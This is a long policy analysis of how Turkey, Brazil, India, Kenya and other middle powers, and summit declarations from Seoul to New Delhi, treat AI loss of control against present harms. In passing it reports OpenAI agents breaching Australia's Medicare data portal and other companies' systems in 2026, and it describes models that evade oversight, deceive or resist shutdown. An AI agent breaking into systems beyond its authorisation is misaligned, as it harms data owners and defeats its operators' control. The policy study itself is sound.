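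Turkey fits this explanation most clearly. Its officials were writing about dependence on foreign technology companies two years before Bletchley, so they already had a settled idea of what losing control would mean when they encountered the new vocabulary. Kenyan officials' concern about data colonialism is similar. The reaction to the Fable block also fits, because most observers read it as a story about a powerful government when they could have read it as one about a dangerous model.

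But a country can pursue sovereignty and still keep the technical idea. India and the UAE want their own AI as much as any country does, and both still included a passage on systems that act outside human control. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that rogue agents and biological threats are neglected because they seem remote in these debates compared with jobs, access and political independence. If so, sovereignty explains what "control" means in Ankara, but the low priority of the technical danger needs a separate explanation.

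None of this explains why India named the risk when the others didn't. The most likely reason is that Balaraman Ravindran had advised on the first International AI Safety Report before he chaired the Indian committee. Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia also had advisers, but Brazil's had no evident part in drafting the bill, and Indonesia's had led the agency behind a strategy published before the Bletchley summit. One case can't prove much, but if one informed drafter matters this much, national outlook may explain less of the gaps in the table than it seems to, and the next revision of a strategy could close them quickly.

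### Australia after the Medicare breach

A serious incident at home might also change how a government sees the risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported that November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

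Schwab and colleagues finished their search on 30 July, after the breach but before the government knew of it, so they recorded Australian policy before any reaction. Australia had 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the binding ones applied only to particular sectors, such as online services. The New South Wales framework didn't cover OpenAI, and the national AI safety institute had no enforcement powers. No binding rule on AI required OpenAI to test whether its agent would break into other systems or to tell the Australian government what had happened, though privacy law may have.

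The Australian press had not prepared its readers for a case like this either. Among the six countries Allaham and colleagues compared, Australia had the highest share of articles from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned malicious use of AI (38.7 per cent) and the lowest share that mentioned the safety and failures of AI systems (14.4 per cent).

Plans for a crackdown suggest that the breach moved AI up the political agenda, but neither the plans nor the phrase "completely unacceptable" shows what ministers think went wrong. They could treat the breach as a leak of health data, a break-in, a failure to notify the government, or a system doing something nobody had asked it to do. The first three readings would lead to stricter privacy rules, stronger defences and a reporting deadline, all of which Australia could adopt without discussing misalignment. Only the last would give it a reason to make developers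 show that their agents stop when told to.

Australia is also an easier case than most. Some of its officials had already written tests for resistance to shutdown, so anyone in government who asked could get the technical interpretation. Turkey's current plan has a careful entry on digital sovereignty but none on loss of control, so a breach by an American company's agent would probably first strengthen the case there for Turkish models. The Australian government also took about three months to find out what had happened, and an incident cannot change a ministry's views if the ministry never learns of it.

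## The argument over whether frontier risk deserves priority

Officials who leave loss of control out of a strategy may be making a sensible choice. Some researchers think rich countries have pushed the subject on everyone else while neglecting harms AI already causes, and others think poor countries lack the resources to work on it yet. Others disagree with both views, arguing that people in countries with no say over frontier AI have the most to fear from it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most middle powers badly underestimate AI but would waste effort trying to regulate the companies that build it.

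### Whose risks are on the agenda

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western governments and companies write the rules for AI and often sideline everyone else's priorities. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. They illustrate these different priorities with the African Union's strategy, which covers electronic waste, water for data centres and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

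Okolo and Raji's evidence is mainly about which countries took part. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the early summits. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed it. Okolo and Raji make the same complaint about the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles, so it does not depend on anyone raising loss of control. Okolo was more specific when she opened a webinar at Brookings (2025), an American think tank, saying that talk of AI safety often puts technical risk ahead of broader harm to society.

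Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, takes a more moderate position. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she calls deception, weapons and loss of control "legitimate concerns". But she thinks safety institutes measure what a model can do and miss what happens once a bank or hospital uses it. A model could pass every frontier test and still mistranslate medical instructions. She cites the UN panel's finding that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides.

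Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure the imbalance in research. They took 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, and used AI models to classify them from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11.3 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

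Two of Silva and Oduro's choices sharpened the contrast. They classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics from the start, as they acknowledge, and they did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic might therefore not be counted as addressing harm to people. The result on race depends less on these choices, because Silva and Oduro recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

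The same data count against the idea that safety research crowded out ethics research. Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a fairly steady share of the total, though their share fell to 4.2 per cent at conferences outside the ethics field. A count of papers can't show whether they would have grown faster without the boom in safety. Safety researchers also wrote little about catastrophes. Only 28 of their papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Just 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, so neither field offers much to a ministry in Nairobi.

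Silva and Oduro have a stronger case on companies' own safety frameworks. These frameworks set thresholds at which a developer has to act on risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. A government that relied on these frameworks would have no assurance that a model treated its citizens fairly.

### Testing the distraction claim

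*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that would have to draw attention away from present harms. Either step could be false. For instance, the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear, in which case the first step would not hold.

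Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simple version of the claim on the public. They ran three preregistered survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

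The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. The second experiment came closest to showing distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. That effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger.

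The experiments included nobody in Turkey, Brazil or Indonesia. They show that fear of catastrophe need not displace worry about bias, so anyone who thinks it would in Brazil should explain why. But they can't show how Brazilians would respond. The British and American participants were already worried about immediate harms, and that worry might be weaker, and easier to displace, where people trust AI more. Surveys have found higher trust in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries. To repeat the experiments in Turkey, Brazil or Indonesia, researchers would also have to translate the headlines into languages where the words for control and safety have other meanings, as earlier sections showed.

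A replication in Turkish or Indonesian would be cheap, but it would not test the version of the claim that matters most for policy, which concerns institutions. Even if people can worry about two things at once, officials have limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require comparing how ministries assigned staff and money before and after the summits.

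National documents from the eight countries show little sign that frontier risks are crowding out other concerns, because those risks take up so little space in them. Crowding out is more plausible internationally, where safety institutes concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and deception and, as Orembo notes, few countries in the Global South belong to their network.

The two kinds of risk are also connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, disinformation can weaken a parliament that might later have to restrain an AI company. This gives officials who care only about catastrophe a reason to work on present harms, but it gives those who care only about present harms little reason to test for misalignment.

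### Safety as a luxury

The case for waiting to prioritise frontier risk starts with scarce resources. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. A health ministry short of nurses can measure what another nurse would do, but not what it would gain from an expert on AI systems that resist shutdown, when no company in the country builds such systems and foreign institutes already test them.

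Iluobe and Selvan call this treating safety as a luxury good, something to address once basic needs are met. They quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has said Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, draws nearly the opposite lesson from poverty and would hurry to adopt the technology: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Neither position leaves much room for work on safety now.

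Iluobe and Selvan grant that the argument has some merit, but they reply that the most important risks for Africa have already arrived, including disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. They also call the trade-off between safety and opportunity "largely artificial" and say that politics partly creates it. In their view, large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent, and optimistic talk about AI makes safety look like an obstacle.

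Their first reply works well for the harms it lists, but misalignment isn't one of them. An official could accept the reply, hire someone to deal with deepfakes, and still put off work on loss of control for ten years. Their argument about lock-in is a stronger reason to prioritize frontier risk. Governments are choosing cloud suppliers, standards and contracts now, and these choices will be hard to reverse. If a ministry builds its benefits system around an AI agent and only later asks how to switch the agent off, it may find that it can't do so without stopping payments.

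The second reply is right that companies exaggerate the conflict, but a small ministry still has limited staff. How much that limit matters depends on what the ministry would have to give up. A national institute for testing frontier models would be a poor use of money in Nairobi, but a procurement clause requiring a working off switch costs almost nothing. Orembo's proposal for a regional institute under the African Union would spread the cost of testing. South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) also recommends that developing countries build safeguards while promoting innovation, rather than waiting.

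Scarcity is also a much better explanation for some of the eight countries than for others. It could explain a gap in Nigeria's rules, but it can't explain why the UAE, which has money for some of the world's largest data centres, has no binding national rule on systems that deceive people.

### Exposure without influence

According to the luxury argument, a country can leave frontier risk to others until it is rich. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) reply in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that weak economies and institutions would make advanced AI more harmful. Their paper, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is about systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected such systems in five to ten years.

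They describe six dangers:

- Companies in rich countries could automate work they now send abroad, which would take away the advantage of cheap labour.
- Armed groups could get autonomous weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, in regions that already have the most conflicts.
- Governments could use tireless AI agents to watch and threaten opponents, where courts and civil society are often too weak to stop them.
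- AI systems could manipulate people who trust technology more and have had less schooling.
- Models trained mostly on Western material could push other cultures aside.
- A misaligned system could kill very large numbers of people, possibly everyone.

Only the last of these is misalignment, and the argument from exposure is weakest there. A poor country with a garment industry has more to lose from automation than Canada does, but human extinction would kill Canadians too. Abungu and colleagues think mass death would be particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. That is a good reason to be angry with the developers, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater in Nairobi than in Toronto.

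Reducing one of the dangers that Abungu and colleagues describe could worsen another. They think that training models on human feedback is too unreliable to prevent misalignment, and that it gives them Western values. They cite a study that attributed a later OpenAI model's more secular answers to this kind of training. A government that demanded better-aligned models might therefore get ones that resist shutdown less but suit its citizens' values worse, unless it also had some say over whose judgements the developers used.

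Their expectations about autonomy have held up well so far. In 2024, their example of an AI agent acting in the world was one that ordered a pizza by phone. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

It is less clear what exposed countries can do about it. Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic measures may have limited use, because people can get round a blocked website and a government may not know which foreign data centre is running a model. They recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, national policies that cover it, and coalitions to press developers and Western governments. An earlier paper by Abungu and two others, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (2023), argued that countries in the Global South can influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk, but Leicht doubts that they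 can change how American companies develop their models.

### Leicht's awareness gap

In *The Awareness Gap* (June 2025), Leicht argues that middle powers don't grasp how fast AI is advancing. His main evidence is how they responded to the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. India was in the second tier, which put its plans for large data centres at risk. Leicht expected outrage or at least bargaining, but found almost no public reaction from senior politicians. He writes that only the UAE understood what it had to offer (money and energy) and negotiated for chips.

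He fears that countries that miss their chance will turn to China, try to obstruct AI progress, or see their economies fail as jobs disappear and foreign developers keep the profits. The countries he has in mind are roughly the G20 without the United States and China. That group includes Turkey, Brazil, Indonesia, India and South Africa but leaves out Kenya, Nigeria and, oddly, the UAE.

A government's silence is weak evidence of ignorance, because it may be bargaining in private or have decided that it has no leverage. The gap he describes is also mostly about economics, so a government could close it completely and still have no view on misalignment. By his measure the UAE is the most aware of these countries, and it got there by buying chips, not by testing models for deception.

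In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. When a middle power's rule becomes a serious burden, a developer can ask Washington to intervene, and few governments will risk retaliation. He also thinks the attempt damages advocates' credibility, since they ask a country to use its limited influence for a global benefit. He recommends that they instead help middle powers protect their economies, avoid conflict and defend themselves against misuse of AI, since criminals may first target countries that are wealthy but slow to prepare.

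Okolo and Orembo worry that work on frontier models displaces work on how AI affects people locally. Leicht takes frontier risk very seriously but has much the same worry about safety advocates in middle powers. Orembo instead wants tests in African languages and ways to appeal against automated decisions, while Leicht wants defensive technology and a national economic strategy.

Leicht weakens his case by conceding that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a very effective tool, though he doubts that the EU could enforce it against a determined developer. If the chapter is effective for now, a large market can influence development, and smaller countries benefit without contributing. That supports his advice for Kenya better than his advice for the EU. India and Brazil are in between, with many users but less power than the EU to make a company comply.

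In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht suggested that a country could build a large data centre for an American developer within about two years and get guaranteed access to its models in return. Under a more demanding plan published by Forethought, a research group, middle powers would first preserve their economic and military leverage, partly by securing access to frontier AI. They would then use that leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This would mean making demands about how a developer trains its model, and Leicht thinks outsiders can't win such demands.

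Both plans assume that the government has something to trade. In a brief comment on Leicht's essay in an online forum, Oladimeji objected that Leicht is really writing for places like Canada and Britain, which have working institutions and technical staff. The problem is serious for Kenya and Nigeria, which would struggle to offer a developer a gigawatt of reliable power.

### Facts and values

More evidence would narrow several of these disagreements. People who call loss of control speculative and people who expect very capable AI within a few years are making different forecasts. The events of 2026 have favoured the second group on what agents can do, but they provide much less evidence about the odds of extinction. Whether frontier risk takes staff away from other work and whether a developer would change a model to keep its customers in Brazil are also factual questions, though nobody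 seems to have collected data on the first.

Evidence can't settle how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller but certain harm. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that, under the principles of risk management, a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Someone could accept that principle and still give a clinic priority, because the people who need it are ill now.

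Silva and Oduro object to the comparison itself. They think whether a harm is treated as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. Orembo similarly describes exclusion from credit or welfare as "existential" for the people excluded. An estimate of the probability of extinction would not answer these objections, because they are about which harms count as catastrophic. Abungu and colleagues, by contrast, include future generations among the people whose harm matters, and point out that many communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for them.

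Leicht's advice also rests partly on the value that a government should serve its own citizens first. This matters less than it seems to for the worst outcomes, because a Brazilian senator who cared only about Brazil would still want to prevent a catastrophe that reached everyone. The senator would then have to ask whether Brazil could do anything to make one less likely.

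## International declarations and the changing language of risk

Governments of countries with no frontier developer can still help word international declarations on frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, six of the eight countries signed a statement about AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. In New Delhi in February 2026, five of the eight endorsed a declaration that contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". India, Indonesia, Kenya and the UAE endorsed both.

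### Seoul and Paris

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreed to by ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU, is the most explicit text in the series that began at Bletchley. The Bletchley governments had mentioned alignment and control in a single phrase. The ministers in Seoul explained that a model could pose "severe risks" if it was able to evade human oversight or tended to do so, including by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. None of the eight countries' own documents both names misalignment and describes how a model might evade human oversight.

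The ministers worried about models that give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and any help a model might give a government's own weapons programme.

Although no one took on an enforceable duty, the ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risk would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

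Turkey signed at Seoul, but none of the 71 AI actions its officials published two months later concerns misalignment. Nigeria also signed, and the idea has left no visible trace in its national rules. Delegations often accept wording that other governments drafted, and the officials who write a national plan may never see it. A signature therefore shows that a government found the idea acceptable, but not that it adopted it.

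Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, promised more than their government did. They were among the 16 companies that signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary but, unlike most Emirati rules, they apply to the model itself.

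France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India co-chaired it. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) omits the thresholds and contains nothing on loss of control, misalignment or weapons. Its paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there. The one specific danger that participants promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. Most of the statement is about access to AI, market concentration, jobs, energy and help for developing countries. The word "safe" appears in a list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure", where its meaning is unclear.

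Seven of the eight countries signed the statement on the day. Turkey did not, and the list of signatories gives no reason. The statement was the first of these summit texts that South Africa signed. The United States and Britain did not sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little that was practical on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

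### Rio and New Delhi

The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that already included Brazil, China, India, Russia, South Africa and the UAE, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In their main declaration, they welcomed Indonesia as a member and Nigeria as a partner country, a lesser status (BRICS, 2025). Turkey and Kenya were neither members nor partners.

The separate BRICS statement on AI governance is the only one of the four texts to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). In it, the leaders warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. Turkish officials have the same concern about ordinary AI. The leaders did not mention loss of control in the AGI passage, the warning a reader of the International AI Safety Report would expect.

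The leaders included parts of the technical idea, but they did not describe a system that resists correction. They wanted humans to have "ultimate authority and oversight" and governments to address "both immediate and long-term risks". In a passage on education, they feared that excessive reliance on AI could affect how people think and decide, which is close to passive loss of control.

The guidelines' examples of malicious use are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. The guidelines cover only non-military AI, which may partly explain why weapons are not on the list. It does not fully explain the omission, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot to grow a virus is also a civilian problem.

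The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has even less on danger. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The section closest to frontier risk is on secure and trusted AI. In it, participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led measures and technical solutions, and noted that it was important to better understand "potential security aspects". The other sections cover access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy.

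The official list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration has 90 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 endorsers in the first days, so a few joined later. Turkey, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that safety still came up in the discussions at New Delhi, even though the event was more of a trade show than a policy conference. Companies also made separate voluntary "frontier" commitments there on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The commitments made in Seoul had also used the word "frontier", but they dealt with a different subject.

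Nidhi Singh of the Carnegie Endowment approved of the new emphasis, writing that the summit had established the spread of AI and its development outcomes as legitimate organising principles for cooperation, "not secondary concerns" to take up once safety was dealt with (Singh 2026). On this view, the summit had corrected an unfair ranking without losing anything. But a text can treat development as equal to safety and still mention safety, as the ministers in Seoul did by giving each its own section.

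The table follows the official texts and their lists of signatories. The Paris list dates from the day of the summit, so it omits any government that joined later.

| Text | Loss of control | Weapons | Main concerns instead | Of the eight, endorsed by | Not endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | yes: evading oversight, deception, self-replication, misalignment | chemical and biological | innovation and inclusivity, alongside safety | India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey, UAE | Brazil, South Africa |
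| Paris statement, February 2025 | no | no | digital divides, market concentration, jobs, energy, information integrity | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, UAE | Turkey |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | no, though it calls for human oversight | no | sovereignty, dependence, access to technology, bias | Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa, UAE (as members) | Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey (not members) |
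| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | no | no | access, adoption, skills, security of AI systems | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, UAE | Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |

### The two UN bodies

The UN General Assembly created two standing bodies through a consensus resolution in August 2025. Unlike a summit declaration, which is fixed once the summit ends, these bodies can return to a subject.

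The experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, so no country belongs to it. They assess evidence on civilian AI but do not prescribe policy, and their September brief on OpenAI's agents showed that loss of control is within their remit. Before the panel presented its first report in July 2026, Bengio warned in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

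The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member state, so all eight countries can take part. It has no power to make rules. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, ties its discussions to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists safe and trustworthy AI as one of a broad range of permitted subjects.

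Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. What they produced was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated declaration. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
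- the divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and above all the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

Safety had its own thematic discussion of nearly three hours on the second day, but it isn't one of the four areas. Some delegations may well have raised loss of control in that session without persuading the rest. The timing didn't help either, since OpenAI's agents were still misbehaving that month and the panel's brief about them came out two months later. Governments will have the brief at the next meeting, which is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

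### Shanghai, Hiroshima and the institutes

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

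Four of the eight countries appear to be founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Indonesia, whose coordinating minister for economic affairs signed. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Brazil, citing Reuters. Kenya and South Africa are on a list in *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*, published by the Nigerian technology site ITEdgeNews. The list is unofficial, but it includes ten African countries, the same number Reuters gave.

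Turkey, India, Nigeria and the UAE are on none of these lists. Membership had grown to 38 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Fudan University (2026) identifies seven of the later signatories, none of them among the eight countries. The other two are unidentified, so one or two of the four may have joined.

The founding agreement commits WAICO to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The wording is broad enough to cover loss of control if the members want it to. The functions reported so far are more practical. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body for communications agencies in former Soviet states, lists common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI. WAICO was not yet fully operational in November, when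 China became the first member to approve the agreement, so nobody knows how its staff will interpret "safe".

The Hiroshima Process Friends Group has a narrower subject and is based on a more specific text. Japan launched the group in 2024 for governments that support the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers to pay attention, when testing models, to whether they could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive hacking, or copy themselves. India, Kenya, Turkey and the UAE appear to have joined. Membership requires nothing of a government, though, because the code is addressed to companies, which decide whether to follow it.

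The network of AI safety institutes does the most technical work. It grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU supported the day before ministers in Seoul agreed a much broader text. None of the eight countries was among those ten, and only Kenya was among the network's founders when it started that November. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, so they have good reason to discuss deception and resistance to shutdown. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing "safety" here too, although much of the work is the same.

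Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, so it could hear about deceptive models in the first and open-source standards in the second. South Africa belongs only to WAICO. The countries with the least access to technical discussions of loss of control also have the fewest specialists at home. The UN panel is the main exception to this unequal access, because anyone can read its briefs.

### The binding treaty

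The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty with binding rules on AI itself, and they apply only to states that ratify it. The WAICO agreement is also a treaty, but it creates an organisation. The Council is a human rights body with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its members adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, five days before the Seoul ministerial statement. The convention does not mention loss of control or CBRN uplift.

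The main reason is probably the Council's mandate. The convention applies to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must identify, assess and reduce those risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. Nothing in the text directs a government to look for models that could help cause a pandemic, although a lawyer could argue, as with Brazil's bill, that a pandemic violates the right to life.

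The exemptions further limit the convention's coverage of frontier risks. The convention does not cover national defence, in keeping with the Council's founding statute of 1949, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government would probably handle biological weapons as a matter of defence or national security. Research and development are also exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. An agent that escaped during testing would raise much the same legal argument as under Brazil's bill.

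Timing also mattered, because the negotiators started in 2022, building on work the Council had begun in 2019, and had only a few months left by the time of the Bletchley summit. The convention also covers AI systems in general and has no separate category for general-purpose models, where a rule on frontier risks would naturally have gone.

The 11 negotiating states from outside the Council were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No country from Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia or the Gulf took part, and neither did China. Of the eight countries, only Turkey took part, as a member of the Council, and it wasn't among the first to sign.

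### Who changed the language?

The Global South's entry into the discussions does not easily explain why the focus shifted from catastrophe to development between Seoul and New Delhi. Mostly European and rich governments negotiated the convention, without India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria, and they also left out catastrophic risks. France invited India, Kenya and Brazil to the 2026 G7 as partner countries, but the AI commitments described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* are mainly about protecting children online, an agenda that poorer countries are unlikely to have imposed on the G7.

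Governments evidently sign declarations for reasons other than the wording on risk, so their signatures don't reliably show what they think about AI risk either. Four of the eight governments signed in Seoul and again in New Delhi 21 months later, and it is unlikely that all four had changed their minds about misalignment in between. Britain signed in Seoul, refused in Paris, and then endorsed the New Delhi text, which had less about safety than the Paris one.

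Hosts have more say over the text, and two of the three countries that hosted or co-hosted summits after Seoul, Brazil and India, were middle powers. When Brazil hosted BRICS, the statement's warning about AGI in a few hands resembled its president's language. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said at the summit that AI must not be "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). China may also have influenced the text. *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, makes that case in its title, and China's 2023 initiative also called for AI to stay under human control. Brazil and China may have influenced different paragraphs.

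India's own guidelines had named loss of control only three months before the summit, so its officials knew about the subject when they left it out of the declaration. They may have thought it belonged in domestic guidance and not at a summit about development. They may also have wanted a text that everyone could sign. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and the head of its delegation in New Delhi said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The United States still endorsed the declaration, but it might have objected to a passage on loss of control, even though the Biden administration had accepted one in Seoul.

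The drafts support the view that the declaration was designed to attract signatories. EU officials circulated the version in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February, nine days before the summit. Apart from grammatical corrections, it matches the final text almost word for word. India then delayed the declaration to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. More countries joined in those last days, but the wording barely changed. The Paris summit was similar. EU delegations had a text on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) describes that text as ready for adoption, with "a minor update in the title".

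The New Delhi draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. That version, with the comments that governments sent in, would be the best evidence available of who changed the language on severe risks. If it had a passage on those risks and the United States struck it out, the change came from a large power. If India's first draft never had such a passage, the change came from India, the host. If Kenya or Brazil asked India to remove the passage or replace it with one on access to computing, then middle powers other than the host had real influence.

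Without those papers, the most likely account is that hosts chose the subject, the wording stayed mild to win American and Chinese signatures, and most of the eight countries accepted what they were given. Brazil and India had influence mainly as hosts. This is a judgement from the outside, and one leaked set of comments could prove it wrong.

The next AI summit may be a cleaner test of whether the host or the signatories shape how declarations describe risk. It is due in Geneva in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, with a rich European country as host. If the Swiss put misalignment back into the text and Indonesia, Kenya and the UAE sign it as readily as they signed in Seoul, the host's choice will seem to have decided the wording. If those governments ask for changes or stay away, it will start to seem that they signed in New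 Delhi because they preferred a text that left misalignment out.

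## What this means for a binding agreement

A government can sign a summit declaration without settling what the words mean. A treaty is harder, because each party must turn the text into domestic rules and somebody must check whether those rules work. Negotiators would probably start from countries' existing rules, few of which deal with the most serious risks.

### What national rules offer

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in their twenty jurisdictions. Of these, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target what a system can do, and 13 target a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a threshold at which a capability becomes unacceptable. Only one deals with weapons of mass destruction, and none with offensive hacking. (The count excludes defence and national security, where states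 may have rules they don't publish.)

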